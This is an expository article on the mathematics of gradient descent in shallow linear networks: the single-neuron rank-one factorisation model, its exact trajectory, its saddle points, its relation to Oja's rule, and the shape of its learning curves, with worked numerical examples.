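# Gradient descent in shallow linear networks: how a single hidden neuron learns and how the loss falls

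## Linear networks, gradient flow and the rank-one model

A linear neural network has no activation functions, the nonlinear steps that an ordinary network applies between layers of weights, so each layer just multiplies its input by a matrix. A shallow linear network has two layers of weights with one row of hidden neurons between them. Because the product of two matrices is also a matrix, the whole network can only compute a linear function, which ordinary least-squares regression can find faster.

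Linear networks are interesting for how they train. Their output is linear in the input, but the weights of the two layers are multiplied together, so the equations for the weights are nonlinear. The training curves can have long flat stretches and sudden drops, as those of ordinary networks often do, but the mathematics stays tractable. *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks* (2024) describes the linear network as a "theoretical surrogate" for practical deep learning. With a single hidden neuron, the path of the weights has an exact formula.

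### From training data to a matrix product

Take a network with two weight matrices, V for the input side and U for the output side. An input vector x produces the values Vᵀx at the hidden neurons and UVᵀx at the output. Column k of V holds the input weights of hidden neuron k, and column k of U holds its output weights. The training data are pairs of an input x and a desired output y. The loss, or cost, is half the squared error summed over these pairs:

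L(U, V) = ½ Σ ‖y − UVᵀx‖²

Here ‖·‖² stands for the sum of the squared entries of a vector or matrix.

One assumption simplifies this a great deal. Whitened inputs are inputs rescaled so that their components are uncorrelated and have equal variance; in suitable units, Σ xxᵀ is then the identity matrix. Expanding the square gives three terms:

L = ½ Σ‖y‖² − ⟨M, UVᵀ⟩ + ½ Σ‖UVᵀx‖²

The matrix M = Σ yxᵀ is the input-output correlation matrix. Its entry in row i and column j adds up output i times input j over the data, and ⟨M, UVᵀ⟩ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry and sums the results. With whitened inputs the third term is simply ½‖UVᵀ‖², and completing the square leaves

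L = ½‖M − UVᵀ‖² + a constant

The constant is the error of the best linear function. It doesn't depend on the weights, so we can drop it. The remaining loss depends on the data only through M, the *target*, and training becomes matrix factorisation, the problem of finding two matrices whose product is close to M. *A Convergence Analysis of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2018) makes the same reduction for networks of any depth.

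Raw data are rarely white. *Asymptotic convergence rate of Dropout on shallow linear neural networks* (2020) shows how to convert the problem to one with white data. If the inputs are the columns of X and the outputs are the columns of Y, the target becomes YXᵀ(XXᵀ)^(−1/2), and the first layer absorbs a factor of (XXᵀ)^(1/2). This preserves the loss up to a constant but changes the coordinates of the weights, which generally changes the path gradient descent takes. Results about where training can end therefore carry over to raw data, but results about the path rely on the assumption that the data are white.

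### Gradient descent and gradient flow

Gradient descent trains the network in steps. The gradient lists the slope of the loss with respect to every weight, and each step subtracts the gradient, multiplied by a small step size η, from the weights. *Gradient flow* is the limit of infinitely small steps. Time t is then η times the number of steps, so that a thousand steps of size 0.001 make one unit of time, and the update rule becomes a differential equation. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, took this limit for the two-layer network. With whitened inputs it reads

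dU/dt = (M − UVᵀ)V  and  dV/dt = (M − UVᵀ)ᵀU

The bracketed term is the remaining error. Each layer changes at a rate proportional to the error multiplied by the other layer, so when both layers are close to zero, both change slowly, even if the error is large. This multiplication causes most of the peculiarities of linear networks.

### Tying the layers and keeping one neuron

Suppose that M is symmetric, which requires as many outputs as inputs, and that the two layers start out equal. The two equations above are then identical, so U and V stay equal for ever and the network's product is UUᵀ. *Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Asymmetric Low-Rank Matrix Factorization* (2021) uses this substitution to pass from separate layers to the symmetric problem. The remaining equation is

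dU/dt = (M − UUᵀ)U

It is also the gradient flow of the loss ¼‖M − UUᵀ‖², the form used in *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow* (2025). The factor is ¼ instead of ½ because a tied weight appears twice in the product, so with ½ it would move twice as fast as the weights in the untied network. With ¼, the weights follow the same path at the same speed, and the learning curve has the same shape at half the height.

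With one hidden neuron, U has a single column v, and the model that the exact theory starts from is

L(v) = ¼‖M − vvᵀ‖²,  dv/dt = (M − vvᵀ)v = Mv − ‖v‖²v

Two notions from linear algebra explain what this neuron can and cannot fit. The *rank* of a matrix is the largest number of its columns of which none is a combination of the others. Every column of vvᵀ is a multiple of v, so its rank is one (or zero, if v is zero). An *eigenvector* of M is a direction q that M stretches without turning, so that Mq = λq, and the stretching factor λ is its *eigenvalue*. A symmetric matrix has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors of length one, and it is the sum of the pieces they define:

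M = λ₁q₁q₁ᵀ + λ₂q₂q₂ᵀ + …

The eigenvalues are in decreasing order. However many tied neurons the network has, it can fit M exactly only if the eigenvalues are non-negative, because UUᵀ never has a negative eigenvalue. A *mode* of the target is an eigenvector and its eigenvalue. When M is not symmetric, a mode is a pair of singular vectors, one for the inputs and one for the outputs, and their singular value. The *strength* of a mode is how much of it the network's current output contains, which for one tied neuron is (qᵢᵀv)². The strength starts near zero and ends at λᵢ if the network learns the mode.

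A single neuron can thus match a target perfectly if the target has only one nonzero mode. With more than one, some error remains however long the network trains. When the strongest mode is strictly stronger than the rest, *Global Convergence Analysis of Deep Linear Networks with A One-neuron Layer* (2022) identifies the best possible fit as that mode alone, at full strength.

### Convex in the product, not in the weights

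A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. Convex losses are easy for gradient descent because every point with zero gradient is a global minimum. The loss ¼‖M − P‖² is convex in the product P = vvᵀ but not in v. The vectors v and −v give the same product, so if one minimises the loss, both do. Their midpoint is v = 0, where the network outputs zero and the loss is higher. The survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Wendin and Altafini, 2025) also attributes the non-convexity to the step from weights to product, since the step from product to loss is convex. *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis* (Baldi and Hornik, 1989) showed that the loss is convex in either layer if the other is fixed, so the difficulty comes from changing both layers together.

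Fitting a single number w to 1 with the loss ½(1 − w)² gives the gradient flow dw/dt = 1 − w. This equation is linear, and the gap 1 − w decays exponentially from any starting point. Gradient flow is also linear for linear regression with many weights, and it always reaches a global minimum. *Support Vectors and Gradient Dynamics of Single-Neuron ReLU Networks* (2022) treats this model, which has no hidden layer, as a contrast case.

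Now fit v² to 1 with the loss ¼(1 − v²)². The flow is

dv/dt = v(1 − v²)

The loss has two minima, at v = 1 and v = −1. The gradient also vanishes at v = 0, where the output is zero and the loss is ¼. A weight that starts at zero therefore stays there, and a weight near zero moves slowly because its speed is proportional to its size. The output v² takes about 4.6 units of time to reach one half from v = 0.01, and 6.9 from v = 0.001. The linear model takes about 0.69 from either starting output, so the size of its initial weights hardly affects the time.

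Researchers call the point at zero a *saddle*, which here means any point where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some direction. With one tied weight, zero is strictly speaking a local maximum, because the loss falls in both directions. Untying the weights produces the familiar saddle shape. Wendin and Altafini work through this case, in which the product of two weights w₁ and w₂ must equal a positive number σ. At the origin, the loss falls in the direction where the weights grow with equal sign and rises where they grow with opposite signs. The minima are also no longer isolated, since every pair with w₁w₂ = σ fits perfectly.

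### Where training can stop

In the one-neuron model, setting dv/dt to zero gives Mv = ‖v‖²v, so the gradient vanishes only when v is zero or an eigenvector whose squared length equals its eigenvalue, v = ±√λᵢ qᵢ. At such an eigenvector, the curvature of the loss in the direction of another eigenvector qⱼ is λᵢ − λⱼ, which is negative when mode j is stronger than mode i. The neuron can therefore be stationary at any mode, but at every mode except the strongest, a small step in the direction of a stronger mode lowers the loss.

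Take a target with eigenvalues 3 and 1, and measure v along the two eigenvectors:

| Position of v | Loss | Kind of point |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2.5 | local maximum |
| (0, ±1) | 2.25 | saddle |
| (±√3, 0) | 0.25 | global minimum |

If the weaker eigenvalue were 0 instead of 1, the origin would also be a saddle in the strict sense, since the loss would rise along the second direction. *Nonconvex Optimization Meets Low-Rank Matrix Factorization* (Chi, Lu and Chen, 2018) uses rank-one factorisation as an introductory example of a non-convex problem that simple methods can still solve.

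The loss surface has no bad local minimum, meaning one where the loss is higher than the best attainable. Baldi and Hornik proved this for two untied layers with any number of hidden neurons up to the number of outputs, under mild conditions on the data. The best product of the two layers is unique and keeps as many of the strongest modes as there are hidden neurons. Every other critical point, where the gradient is zero, is a saddle. The factors are never unique, because inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between the layers leaves the product unchanged. *The Global Optimization Geometry of Low-Rank Matrix Optimization* (2017) confirms that there are no bad minima when the target's rank is lower than, equal to or higher than the rank the network can produce. The last case is the usual one for a single neuron.

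Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, extended the result to linear networks of any depth and settled a conjecture published in 1989. In a shallow network every saddle is *strict*, meaning that the loss curves downwards in at least one direction. But deeper networks also have saddles without any such direction, and the loss can be much flatter near them.

The survey by Wendin and Altafini is the most complete current account, but it assumes that the hidden layers are at least as wide as the output. At every critical point of such a network, each mode is either present at full strength or missing. A target with d distinct modes therefore allows 2ᵈ combinations, and the loss at each is half the sum of the squared singular values of the missing modes. One neuron can hold at most one mode, so it has only d + 1 of these combinations. Wendin and Altafini also show that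 every gradient flow path is bounded and converges to a single critical point. Gradient methods almost surely avoid strict saddles, so a shallow network with random initial weights can be expected to end at a global minimum.

A theorem about where training ends gives little information about how long it takes to get there. Baldi warned early on that the many saddles could cause trouble for simple gradient descent, and that saddles with lower loss may have fewer directions of escape.

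### Origins of the model

The equation for v closely resembles one from Oja (1982), *A Simplified Neuron Model as a Principal Component Analyzer*. Oja studied a single linear neuron with a Hebbian rule, which strengthens a connection when the signals on both sides of it are strong, and a normalisation that stops the growth. Averaged over the inputs, the weights z obey dz/dt = Cz − (zᵀCz)z, where C is the correlation matrix of the inputs. The first term is the same as in the rank-one model and pulls the weights towards the strongest eigenvector. The equations differ only in the second term, which limits growth. It brings Oja's weights to length one, whereas gradient flow brings v to length √λ₁. Baldi and Hornik noted the similarity in 1989, when they described the error surface. Neither work gave the time course for a two-layer network, but Fukumizu (1998) did in *Effect of Batch Learning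 in Multilayer Neural Networks*, while investigating why networks with surplus hidden units often generalise better in the middle of training than at the end. For layers that start with matching sizes, Fukumizu stacked the two weight matrices into one, obtained an equation much like Oja's, and solved it in closed form. Saxe and colleagues then found solutions for each mode separately, which tied the plateaus and drops of the training curve to particular modes of the data.

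### Terms for the course of training

The *initialisation scale* is the size of the random weights at the start of training. When it is small, training begins close to the saddle at the origin, and the loss goes through a *plateau*, a period in which it hardly changes. With several neurons, there may be more than one plateau. In *saddle-to-saddle dynamics*, training passes near a sequence of saddles, with a plateau at each and a drop in the loss between them. During the first plateau, the weights may already be turning towards the target's modes while the loss stays at its starting value. This is called *silent alignment*.

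Researchers also distinguish between *lazy* and *rich* learning. In lazy learning, the weights barely move and the error decays exponentially, much as in the linear scalar example. In rich learning, the weights reorganise around the target's modes. A small initialisation scale makes the rich regime more likely. Wendin and Altafini stress that width alone does not determine the regime, since a suitable choice of initial weights can make a finite-width network lazy or prevent an infinitely wide one from being lazy.

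When the two layers are free to differ, their *imbalance* is the difference between the squared sizes of the input and output weights. The weights are *balanced* when this difference is zero, as it always is in the tied model. For two scalar weights u and v with product uv and target y, gradient flow changes u² and v² at the same rate, 2uv(y − uv), so u² − v² stays constant. *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks* (2021) starts from this scalar case and extends its consequences to matrices.

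## How a single hidden neuron moves

The loss of the one-neuron model is a polynomial in the weights. Multiplying out ¼‖M − vvᵀ‖² gives

L(v) = ¼‖M‖² − ½vᵀMv + ¼‖v‖⁴

Its negative gradient is the flow given earlier:

dv/dt = Mv − ‖v‖²v

The term Mv comes from the overlap between the output and the target. It stretches v most along the strongest mode, so it turns v towards that mode. The term −‖v‖²v comes from the size of the output and points towards the origin, so it shortens v without turning it. Because this term is cubic in v, it has little effect while the weights are small. Since only Mv turns v, we can solve for the direction first and the length afterwards.

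### One equation for each mode

Write cᵢ = qᵢᵀv for the component of v along the eigenvector qᵢ, so that the strength of mode i is cᵢ². Multiplying the flow by qᵢᵀ and using Mqᵢ = λᵢqᵢ gives

dcᵢ/dt = (λᵢ − ‖v‖²)cᵢ,  where ‖v‖² = c₁² + c₂² + …

The modes affect each other only through the squared length ‖v‖², which is the same in every equation. A component grows in size while ‖v‖² is below its eigenvalue and shrinks once ‖v‖² is above it. Weaker modes therefore contribute to the network's output for a while and then fade. Because the rate of change is proportional to cᵢ, a component never changes sign, and one that starts at zero stays there.

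Dividing the equation by cᵢ gives the growth rate of ln|cᵢ|. Subtracting the equation for another mode j removes ‖v‖², and what remains is easy to integrate:

cᵢ(t)/cⱼ(t) = (cᵢ(0)/cⱼ(0)) · exp((λᵢ − λⱼ)t)

This holds throughout training, even after the weights are no longer small. The ratios determine the direction of v up to sign, and the signs never change, so the direction at time t depends only on the initial direction and the eigenvalues. The initialisation scale affects only the length of v as the neuron turns, not how fast it turns.

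The neuron's direction follows a continuous version of power iteration. Power iteration finds a matrix's eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue in absolute value by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix and rescaling the result to length one. Each round multiplies c₁/c₂, the ratio of the vector's components along the first two eigenvectors, by λ₁/λ₂. At time t the neuron points along exp(Mt)v₀, where v₀ is its starting point and exp(Mt) is the matrix with the same eigenvectors as M and eigenvalues exp(λᵢt). One unit of time is therefore equivalent to one round of power iteration with exp(M).

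The replacement makes the speed depend on the gap between eigenvalues instead of their ratio. Suppose the second component has to shrink a hundredfold relative to the first. Ordinary power iteration needs 7 rounds if the eigenvalues are 2 and 1, and 49 rounds if they are 11 and 10. The neuron takes ln 100 ≈ 4.6 units of time in both cases.

### How the length grows

Let r = ‖v‖² be the squared length, and let R = vᵀMv/‖v‖² be the average eigenvalue, with each mode weighted by its share of r. Numerical analysts call R the Rayleigh quotient. Multiplying the flow by 2vᵀ gives

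dr/dt = 2r(R − r)

If R were constant, r would grow logistically, exponentially at first and then levelling off at R. But R rises as the neuron turns, because the stronger modes make up a growing share of the squared length. It rises at twice the variance of the eigenvalues under the same weights, which is never negative. If r starts below R, as it does from any small start with some component on a positive mode, it stays below R, so the neuron lengthens throughout training and never overshoots.

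### The exact path

Since v always points along exp(Mt)v₀, the only unknown is a scale factor. Set v(t) = a(t)·exp(Mt)v₀ with a(0) = 1 and substitute this into the flow. The terms with M cancel and leave

da/dt = −a³‖exp(Mt)v₀‖²

Dividing by −½a³ turns this into an equation for 1/a², whose derivative is 2‖exp(Mt)v₀‖². Integrating from 0 to t gives the full solution:

v(t) = exp(Mt)v₀ / √D(t),  D(t) = 1 + 2∫₀ᵗ ‖exp(Ms)v₀‖² ds

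We can confirm this by differentiating. The numerator contributes Mv and the denominator contributes −(D′/2D)v. Since D′ = 2‖exp(Mt)v₀‖², we have D′/2D = ‖exp(Mt)v₀‖²/D = ‖v‖². The derivative is therefore Mv − ‖v‖²v, as required, and D(0) = 1 gives the right starting point.

The integral is elementary once we write it in terms of the modes:

D(t) = 1 + Σ cⱼ(0)² (exp(2λⱼt) − 1)/λⱼ

A mode with eigenvalue zero contributes 2cⱼ(0)²t instead. If the initial weights are small, D stays close to 1 for a long time, and v grows as if the flow were dv/dt = Mv. This phase ends when the first mode's term in the sum reaches about 1, near t = (1/λ₁) ln(√λ₁/|c₁(0)|). Dividing the initial weights by ten delays this by ln(10)/λ₁. Much later, the first mode's term outgrows all the others, the exponentials in the numerator and denominator cancel, and v settles at √λ₁q₁ if c₁(0) is positive or −√λ₁q₁ if it is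 negative.

Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, give the formula for any number of neurons. With one neuron, it equals vvᵀ, where v is the solution above. They study networks whose hidden neurons square their input, and under simplifying assumptions they reduce training to the same flow. They trace the formula to a 1994 analysis of Oja's rule. *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow* derives an equivalent matrix formula by treating the flow as a Riccati equation, a well-studied type of quadratic differential equation.

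It may seem lucky that a cubic differential equation has such a simple solution. A change of variables from Mohammadi, Tinati and colleagues (2024), in *Stability properties of gradient flow dynamics for the symmetric low-rank matrix factorization*, explains it. With one neuron, the new variables are the ratios hⱼ = cⱼ/c₁ and the inverse strength H = 1/c₁², and they obey

dhⱼ/dt = −(λ₁ − λⱼ)hⱼ

dH/dt = −2λ₁H + 2(1 + Σhⱼ²)

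The ratios decay independently of H, so their equation can be solved first and their squares substituted into the equation for H. Both steps require only first-year calculus. With more neurons there is a third equation, which remains nonlinear, but its variable is always zero for a single neuron.

### A worked example

Take a target with eigenvalues 2 and 1, and start both components at 0.01. The ratio c₂/c₁ is then e^(−t), and solving the equation for H gives

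c₁(t)² = 1 / (½ + e^(−2t) + 9998.5·e^(−4t))

| t | c₁ | c₂ | c₂/c₁ | Angle between v and q₁ | ‖v‖² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1.000 | 45° | 0.0002 |
| 1 | 0.074 | 0.027 | 0.368 | 20° | 0.006 |
| 2 | 0.508 | 0.069 | 0.135 | 7.7° | 0.263 |
| 2.48 | 1.001 | 0.084 | 0.084 | 4.8° | 1.008 |
| 3 | 1.332 | 0.066 | 0.050 | 2.9° | 1.778 |
| 4 | 1.412 | 0.026 | 0.018 | 1.0° | 1.995 |
| 5 | 1.414 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.4° | 2.000 |

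The first mode reaches half its final strength, c₁² = 1, near t = 2.48. By then c₂/c₁ is about 0.08, so the neuron is within five degrees of its final direction. The second component peaks when ‖v‖² reaches the second eigenvalue, 1. This happens at almost the same time, but only because the second eigenvalue is half the first. At its peak, the second mode has a strength of about 0.007 out of a possible 1.

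If both components started at 0.001 instead, the ratio and angle columns would not change. The first mode would reach half strength about 1.15 units of time later, and the neuron would by then be within 1.5 degrees of q₁.

### Stationary points and their curvature

Provided that the positive eigenvalues are distinct, the flow stops only at the points already found: the origin and ±√λᵢqᵢ with λᵢ > 0.

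The curvature of the loss comes from its matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, which for this model is

‖v‖²I + 2vvᵀ − M

At each stationary point the eigenvectors of M are also eigenvectors of the Hessian, so we can read off the curvature in each direction:

| Stationary point | Direction | Curvature | With eigenvalues 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | qᵢ | −λᵢ | −2 and −1 |
| ±√λₖqₖ | qₖ (longer or shorter) | 2λₖ | 4 at the first mode, 2 at the second |
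| ±√λₖqₖ | qᵢ, i ≠ k (turning) | λₖ − λᵢ | 1 at the first mode, −1 at the second |

Near a stationary point, a small displacement changes at a rate equal to the magnitude of the curvature, decaying if the curvature is positive and growing if it is negative. A neuron near the origin therefore grows along qᵢ at rate λᵢ. A neuron at a weaker mode k is stable in length but unstable in direction, because any component along a stronger mode i grows at rate λᵢ − λₖ.

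At the minima ±√λ₁q₁ all the curvatures are positive, but this depends on the network having only one neuron. Mohammadi and colleagues also analysed networks with at least as many neurons as the target has positive eigenvalues, and proved that every equilibrium with a positive mode missing is unstable. In such a network, fitting only the strongest mode leaves a spare neuron that can grow along q₂ at rate λ₂. A single neuron can gain a component along q₂ only by turning away from q₁, which worsens the fit to the first mode more than it improves the fit to the second.

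Absil and Kurdyka (2006), in *On the stable equilibrium points of gradient systems*, showed that under gradient flow a local minimum can be unstable and a stable point need not be a local minimum, even when the loss has derivatives of every order. They also proved that the stable points are exactly the local minima if the loss is real analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. The loss here is a polynomial, so this result applies.

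The smallest curvature at the minimum sets the speed of the final approach. Martin and colleagues give a rate that, for one neuron, is the smaller of 2λ₁ and λ₁ − λ₂. Their result also covers targets with negative eigenvalues, but for a non-negative target λ₁ − λ₂ is always smaller, so the end of training is mostly a slow correction of direction. In the worked example, the rate is 1, and c₂ falls by a factor of about 2.7 between t = 4 and t = 5. At t = 5, c₂ is still 0.0095, while c₁ is within 0.0001 of its final value.

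This rate can be very small. Martin and colleagues point out that the eigenvalues of large random matrices are closely spaced. For networks whose width grows with the input dimension, they expect the guaranteed rate to shrink in inverse proportion to the dimension, though only a few directions are that slow.

### Which starts reach the minimum

When the top eigenvalue is positive and strictly larger than the rest, the closed form shows where a single neuron ends up. It converges to the global minimum √λ₁q₁ if c₁(0) is positive and to the global minimum −√λ₁q₁ if c₁(0) is negative. If c₁(0) = 0, c₁ stays at zero, and the neuron converges to a saddle of the full loss along the strongest positive mode on which v₀ has a component. If v₀ has components only on modes with eigenvalue zero, the neuron shrinks to the origin, with ‖v‖² falling roughly as 1/(2t).

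The failing starts form the plane perpendicular to q₁ (a hyperplane, in more than three dimensions). This plane has zero volume, so random initial weights drawn from a continuous distribution miss it with probability one, but starts near it can be slow. For example, with eigenvalues 2 and 1 and c₂(0) = 0.01 as before, but c₁(0) = 0.000001, the neuron first grows along the wrong eigenvector, and at t = 7 the second mode is at 99% of its full strength. The first component grows relative to the second at rate 1, so the two are equal at t = 9.2. By t = 12 the first mode is at 99% of its full strength and the second has almost vanished. Even a single neuron can therefore pause at a saddle on its way to the minimum, and someone who stopped training at t = 7 could easily mistake the saddle for the minimum.

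Recent stability analyses reach compatible conclusions without using the one-neuron formula. Martin and colleagues prove that, if the eigenvalues are all different and the initial weights have a continuous random distribution, the flow converges with probability one to the best fit that the number of neurons allows. Their proof combines a classification of the local minima with the general fact that gradient flow almost never ends at a strict saddle. It works for any width, but it doesn't identify the initial weights from which the flow fails to reach the best fit.

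Mohammadi and colleagues give a necessary and sufficient condition on the initialization for recovering the positive part of the target, but their theorem requires as many neurons as there are positive eigenvalues. It therefore covers a single neuron only when the target has one positive eigenvalue, in which case the condition is c₁(0) ≠ 0. For one neuron, the closed form is the stronger result because it also covers targets with several positive eigenvalues and gives the time course. The general theorems matter more for wider networks.

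### When the top eigenvalue is repeated

If λ₁ = λ₂, the ratio c₁/c₂ never changes. The flow removes the weaker modes but preserves the direction of the neuron's component in the top eigenspace, the set of all linear combinations of q₁ and q₂. Every vector of length √λ₁ in that eigenspace is a global minimum, so the minima form a circle, or a sphere if more than two eigenvalues are tied. The neuron converges to the point on the circle in the direction of v₀'s projection onto the eigenspace. The curvature along the circle is zero, so the second-derivative test is inconclusive, but Absil and Kurdyka's theorem still shows that these points are stable because they are minima.

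A tie between the top eigenvalues does not slow learning, because any point on the circle fits equally well. *Fast global convergence of gradient descent for low-rank matrix approximation* (2023) proves that gradient descent converges fast from moderate as well as small random starts when there is such a tie.

Near-ties cause more trouble if the aim is to find the eigenvector q₁. With eigenvalues 2 and 1.99 and c₁ = c₂ = 0.01 at the start, the neuron is close to its full length by t = 4 but still at about 45 degrees to q₁. Shrinking c₂/c₁ to 0.01 takes about 460 units of time. The misalignment is hard to detect from the loss, which at 45 degrees is only about 0.005 above its minimum.

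### Oja's rule and the difference in length

With M in place of the input correlation matrix, Oja's rule is dz/dt = Mz − (zᵀMz)z. It differs from gradient flow only in how large a multiple of the current vector it subtracts. That multiple has no effect on direction. If u is the vector rescaled to length one, both rules give

du/dt = Mu − (uᵀMu)u

Two neurons that start in the same direction, one following Oja's rule and the other following gradient flow, therefore point in the same direction for ever. Their lengths differ. With s = ‖z‖² and the same average eigenvalue R as before,

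ds/dt = 2sR(1 − s) under Oja's rule,  dr/dt = 2r(R − r) under gradient flow

Oja's neuron, which settles at length one, finds the strongest eigenvector but does not store the eigenvalue. Gradient flow stores both, which it must do to fit M. Oja's rule also has a slightly simpler solution, because the integral in the denominator can be done for any M at once:

z(t) = exp(Mt)z₀ / √(1 − ‖z₀‖² + ‖exp(Mt)z₀‖²)

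From the starting point of the worked example, Oja's neuron reaches half its final squared length at t = 2.30, compared with 2.48 for gradient flow.

The difference becomes serious if M has negative eigenvalues. In *Global Convergence of Oja's Component Flow for General Square Matrices*, Tsuzuki and Ohki (2025) give an example where M has eigenvalues 1 and −1, and v starts on the eigenvector for −1 with length above one. R is then −1, and the length grows instead of returning to one. If the starting length is 2, the formula above gives an infinite length at t ≈ 0.14. Gradient flow from the same point shrinks to zero, because the term −‖v‖²v always points inwards.

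Tsuzuki and Ohki make length one stable by adding a large enough constant a to every eigenvalue, which raises R by a. The gaps between eigenvalues stay the same, so the direction follows the same path. In a simulation with a fixed step of 0.1, rounding and step errors pushed the unmodified rule off length one, while the rule with a = 2 or a = 4 returned to it. The same shift in the gradient flow would also preserve the direction, but the neuron would end at squared length λ₁ + a and no longer fit the original target.

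The paper's main theorem covers matrices that need not be symmetric. Earlier work on such matrices had mostly proved convergence only from nearby starting points. For a single neuron of length one, if one eigenvalue has a larger real part than all the others, the neuron converges exponentially to the corresponding eigenvector from almost every starting point. The exceptions lie in the plane spanned by the remaining eigenvectors. When M is symmetric, this is again the plane perpendicular to q₁, but in general it can be tilted.

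Bodin and Macris (2021), in *Rank-One Matrix Estimation*, ran gradient descent on a sphere, so v can change direction but not length. Their target is a rank-one matrix with random noise added to every entry. They derived explicit formulas for the overlap between the estimate and the true vector throughout training, in the limit of many dimensions. Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, extend the flow to untied layers by stacking the input and output weights into one matrix. The resulting equation has the same form, provided that the inputs are white and the imbalance between the layers has a suitable structure.

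## How the loss falls along the trajectory

Substituting the exact path into the loss gives the learning curve, but its main feature already follows from the chain rule. The loss changes at a rate equal to its gradient times dv/dt. Under gradient flow dv/dt is minus the gradient, so

dL/dt = −‖dv/dt‖²

The loss therefore never rises, and it is flat exactly where the neuron is slow. In terms of the components cᵢ, the squared speed is

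‖dv/dt‖² = Σ (λᵢ − ‖v‖²)²cᵢ²

Near the origin, the loss falls at a rate of roughly Σ λᵢ²cᵢ². With eigenvalues λᵢ around 1 and components cᵢ of 0.01, it falls by about 0.0001 per unit of time, too little to see on a plot. The neuron also learns slowly near the saddles at the weaker modes. *Direction-Magnitude Decomposition for Low-Rank Matrix Optimization* (2026) plots the error and the gradient for a related factorisation method. The gradient becomes small at each plateau in the error, as the weights pass a saddle.

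### The S-curve for a single mode

Take a target with one mode, M = λqqᵀ, and a neuron that already points along q. Only its squared length s matters, and s is also the strength of the mode. The flow reduces to

ds/dt = 2s(λ − s)

This makes s/(λ − s) grow as exp(2λt). Solving for s gives a logistic curve:

s(t) = λ / (1 + exp(−2λ(t − T))),  T = (1/(2λ)) ln(λ/s₀ − 1)

Here s₀ is the starting value of s, and T is the time at which the mode reaches half strength. The loss is ¼(λ − s)², compared with ¼λ² at the origin, so

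L(t)/L(origin) = 1 / (1 + exp(2λ(t − T)))²

With λ = 1 and s₀ = 0.0001, T is about 4.6:

| t | Strength s | L/L(origin) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9998 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.989 |
| 3 | 0.039 | 0.924 |
| 4 | 0.230 | 0.593 |
| 4.6 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.688 | 0.097 |
| 6 | 0.942 | 0.003 |

Growth from 10% to 90% of full strength takes ln(9)/λ, or 2.2 units of time here, regardless of s₀, which affects only the wait beforehand. If s₀ is 10⁻¹² instead, T rises to 13.8 but this growth still takes 2.2, so the curve looks almost like a step on a plot of the whole run.

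The loss has fallen to a quarter of its initial value by the time the strength reaches half its final value, so the loss curve is not a mirror image of the strength curve. The loss falls fastest earlier, when the strength is one third of its final value. Early in training, the drop in the loss is proportional to the strength. Late in training, the remaining loss is proportional to the square of the gap between the strength and its final value, so the loss decays at rate 4λ while the gap shrinks at rate 2λ.

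The weights change smoothly even when the loss drops suddenly. During the plateau, the strength s grows by a factor of about 7.4 per unit of time (for λ = 1), and a plot of ln s is almost a straight line until the mode is nearly learned. A sudden drop in the loss is therefore poor evidence of a sudden change in any one component. The same caution applies to much larger models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, describes experiments in which a sharp transition came from many attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between positions in the text. Many of the heads developed gradually and their contributions roughly added up, which is a different mechanism from the one here.

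The time to go from any strength s₀ to any other strength s₁ is

t = (1/(2λ)) ln( s₁(λ − s₀) / (s₀(λ − s₁)) )

Saxe and colleagues derived this learning-time formula for two separate layers of equal size. They concluded that the time to learn a mode is inversely proportional to its strength in the target, apart from a weak logarithmic factor. Because of this factor, doubling λ to 2 in the example reduces T from 4.61 to 2.48, slightly more than half its original value.

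As in the earlier scalar example, a model that learns the matrix directly has no plateau. Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky (2026) use this model as a baseline in *The Accuracy Well*. Under gradient flow with white inputs, its matrix at time t is exp(−t) times its starting value plus (1 − exp(−t)) times the target, so strong and weak modes approach their targets at the same rate. In the two-layer network, the plateau and the learning of strong modes before weak ones both come from multiplying the layers.

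### Starts that point elsewhere

A random neuron points mostly away from the target. Let a be its component along q and b the length of everything perpendicular to q, with starting values a₀ and b₀. The closed form for v gives the exact squares, which share a denominator:

D(t) = 1 + 2b₀²t + a₀²(exp(2λt) − 1)/λ

a(t)² = a₀² exp(2λt)/D(t),  b(t)² = b₀²/D(t)

The loss is then

L = ¼[(λ − a²)² + 2a²b² + b⁴]

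The first term is the missing part of the target, the middle term comes from the neuron pointing partly along the target and partly perpendicular to it, and the last term is output unrelated to the target. If a₀ is zero, the neuron has only its perpendicular part, and b² = b₀²/(1 + 2b₀²t). *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow* gives the same curve for modes with eigenvalue zero in wider networks whose starting weights line up with the target's eigenvectors.

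The target mode reaches half strength at the time T that satisfies

a₀² exp(2λT) = λ − a₀² + 2λb₀²T

For a small start the last two terms are negligible, which leaves the waiting time found earlier, T ≈ (1/(2λ)) ln(λ/a₀²). If the neuron starts with squared length s₀ in a random direction in d dimensions, a₀² is typically around s₀/d, so the wait is longer than for an aligned start by about

ln(d)/(2λ)

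With λ = 1, the extra wait is 2.3 for 100 dimensions and 4.6 for 10,000. For Gaussian weights, random variation in a₀² adds another 0.6/λ on average, and the wait varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.1/λ. These figures hold when the total length of v stays fixed as d grows. If the typical size of each weight stays fixed instead, so does that of the component along the target, and a small start has no extra wait.

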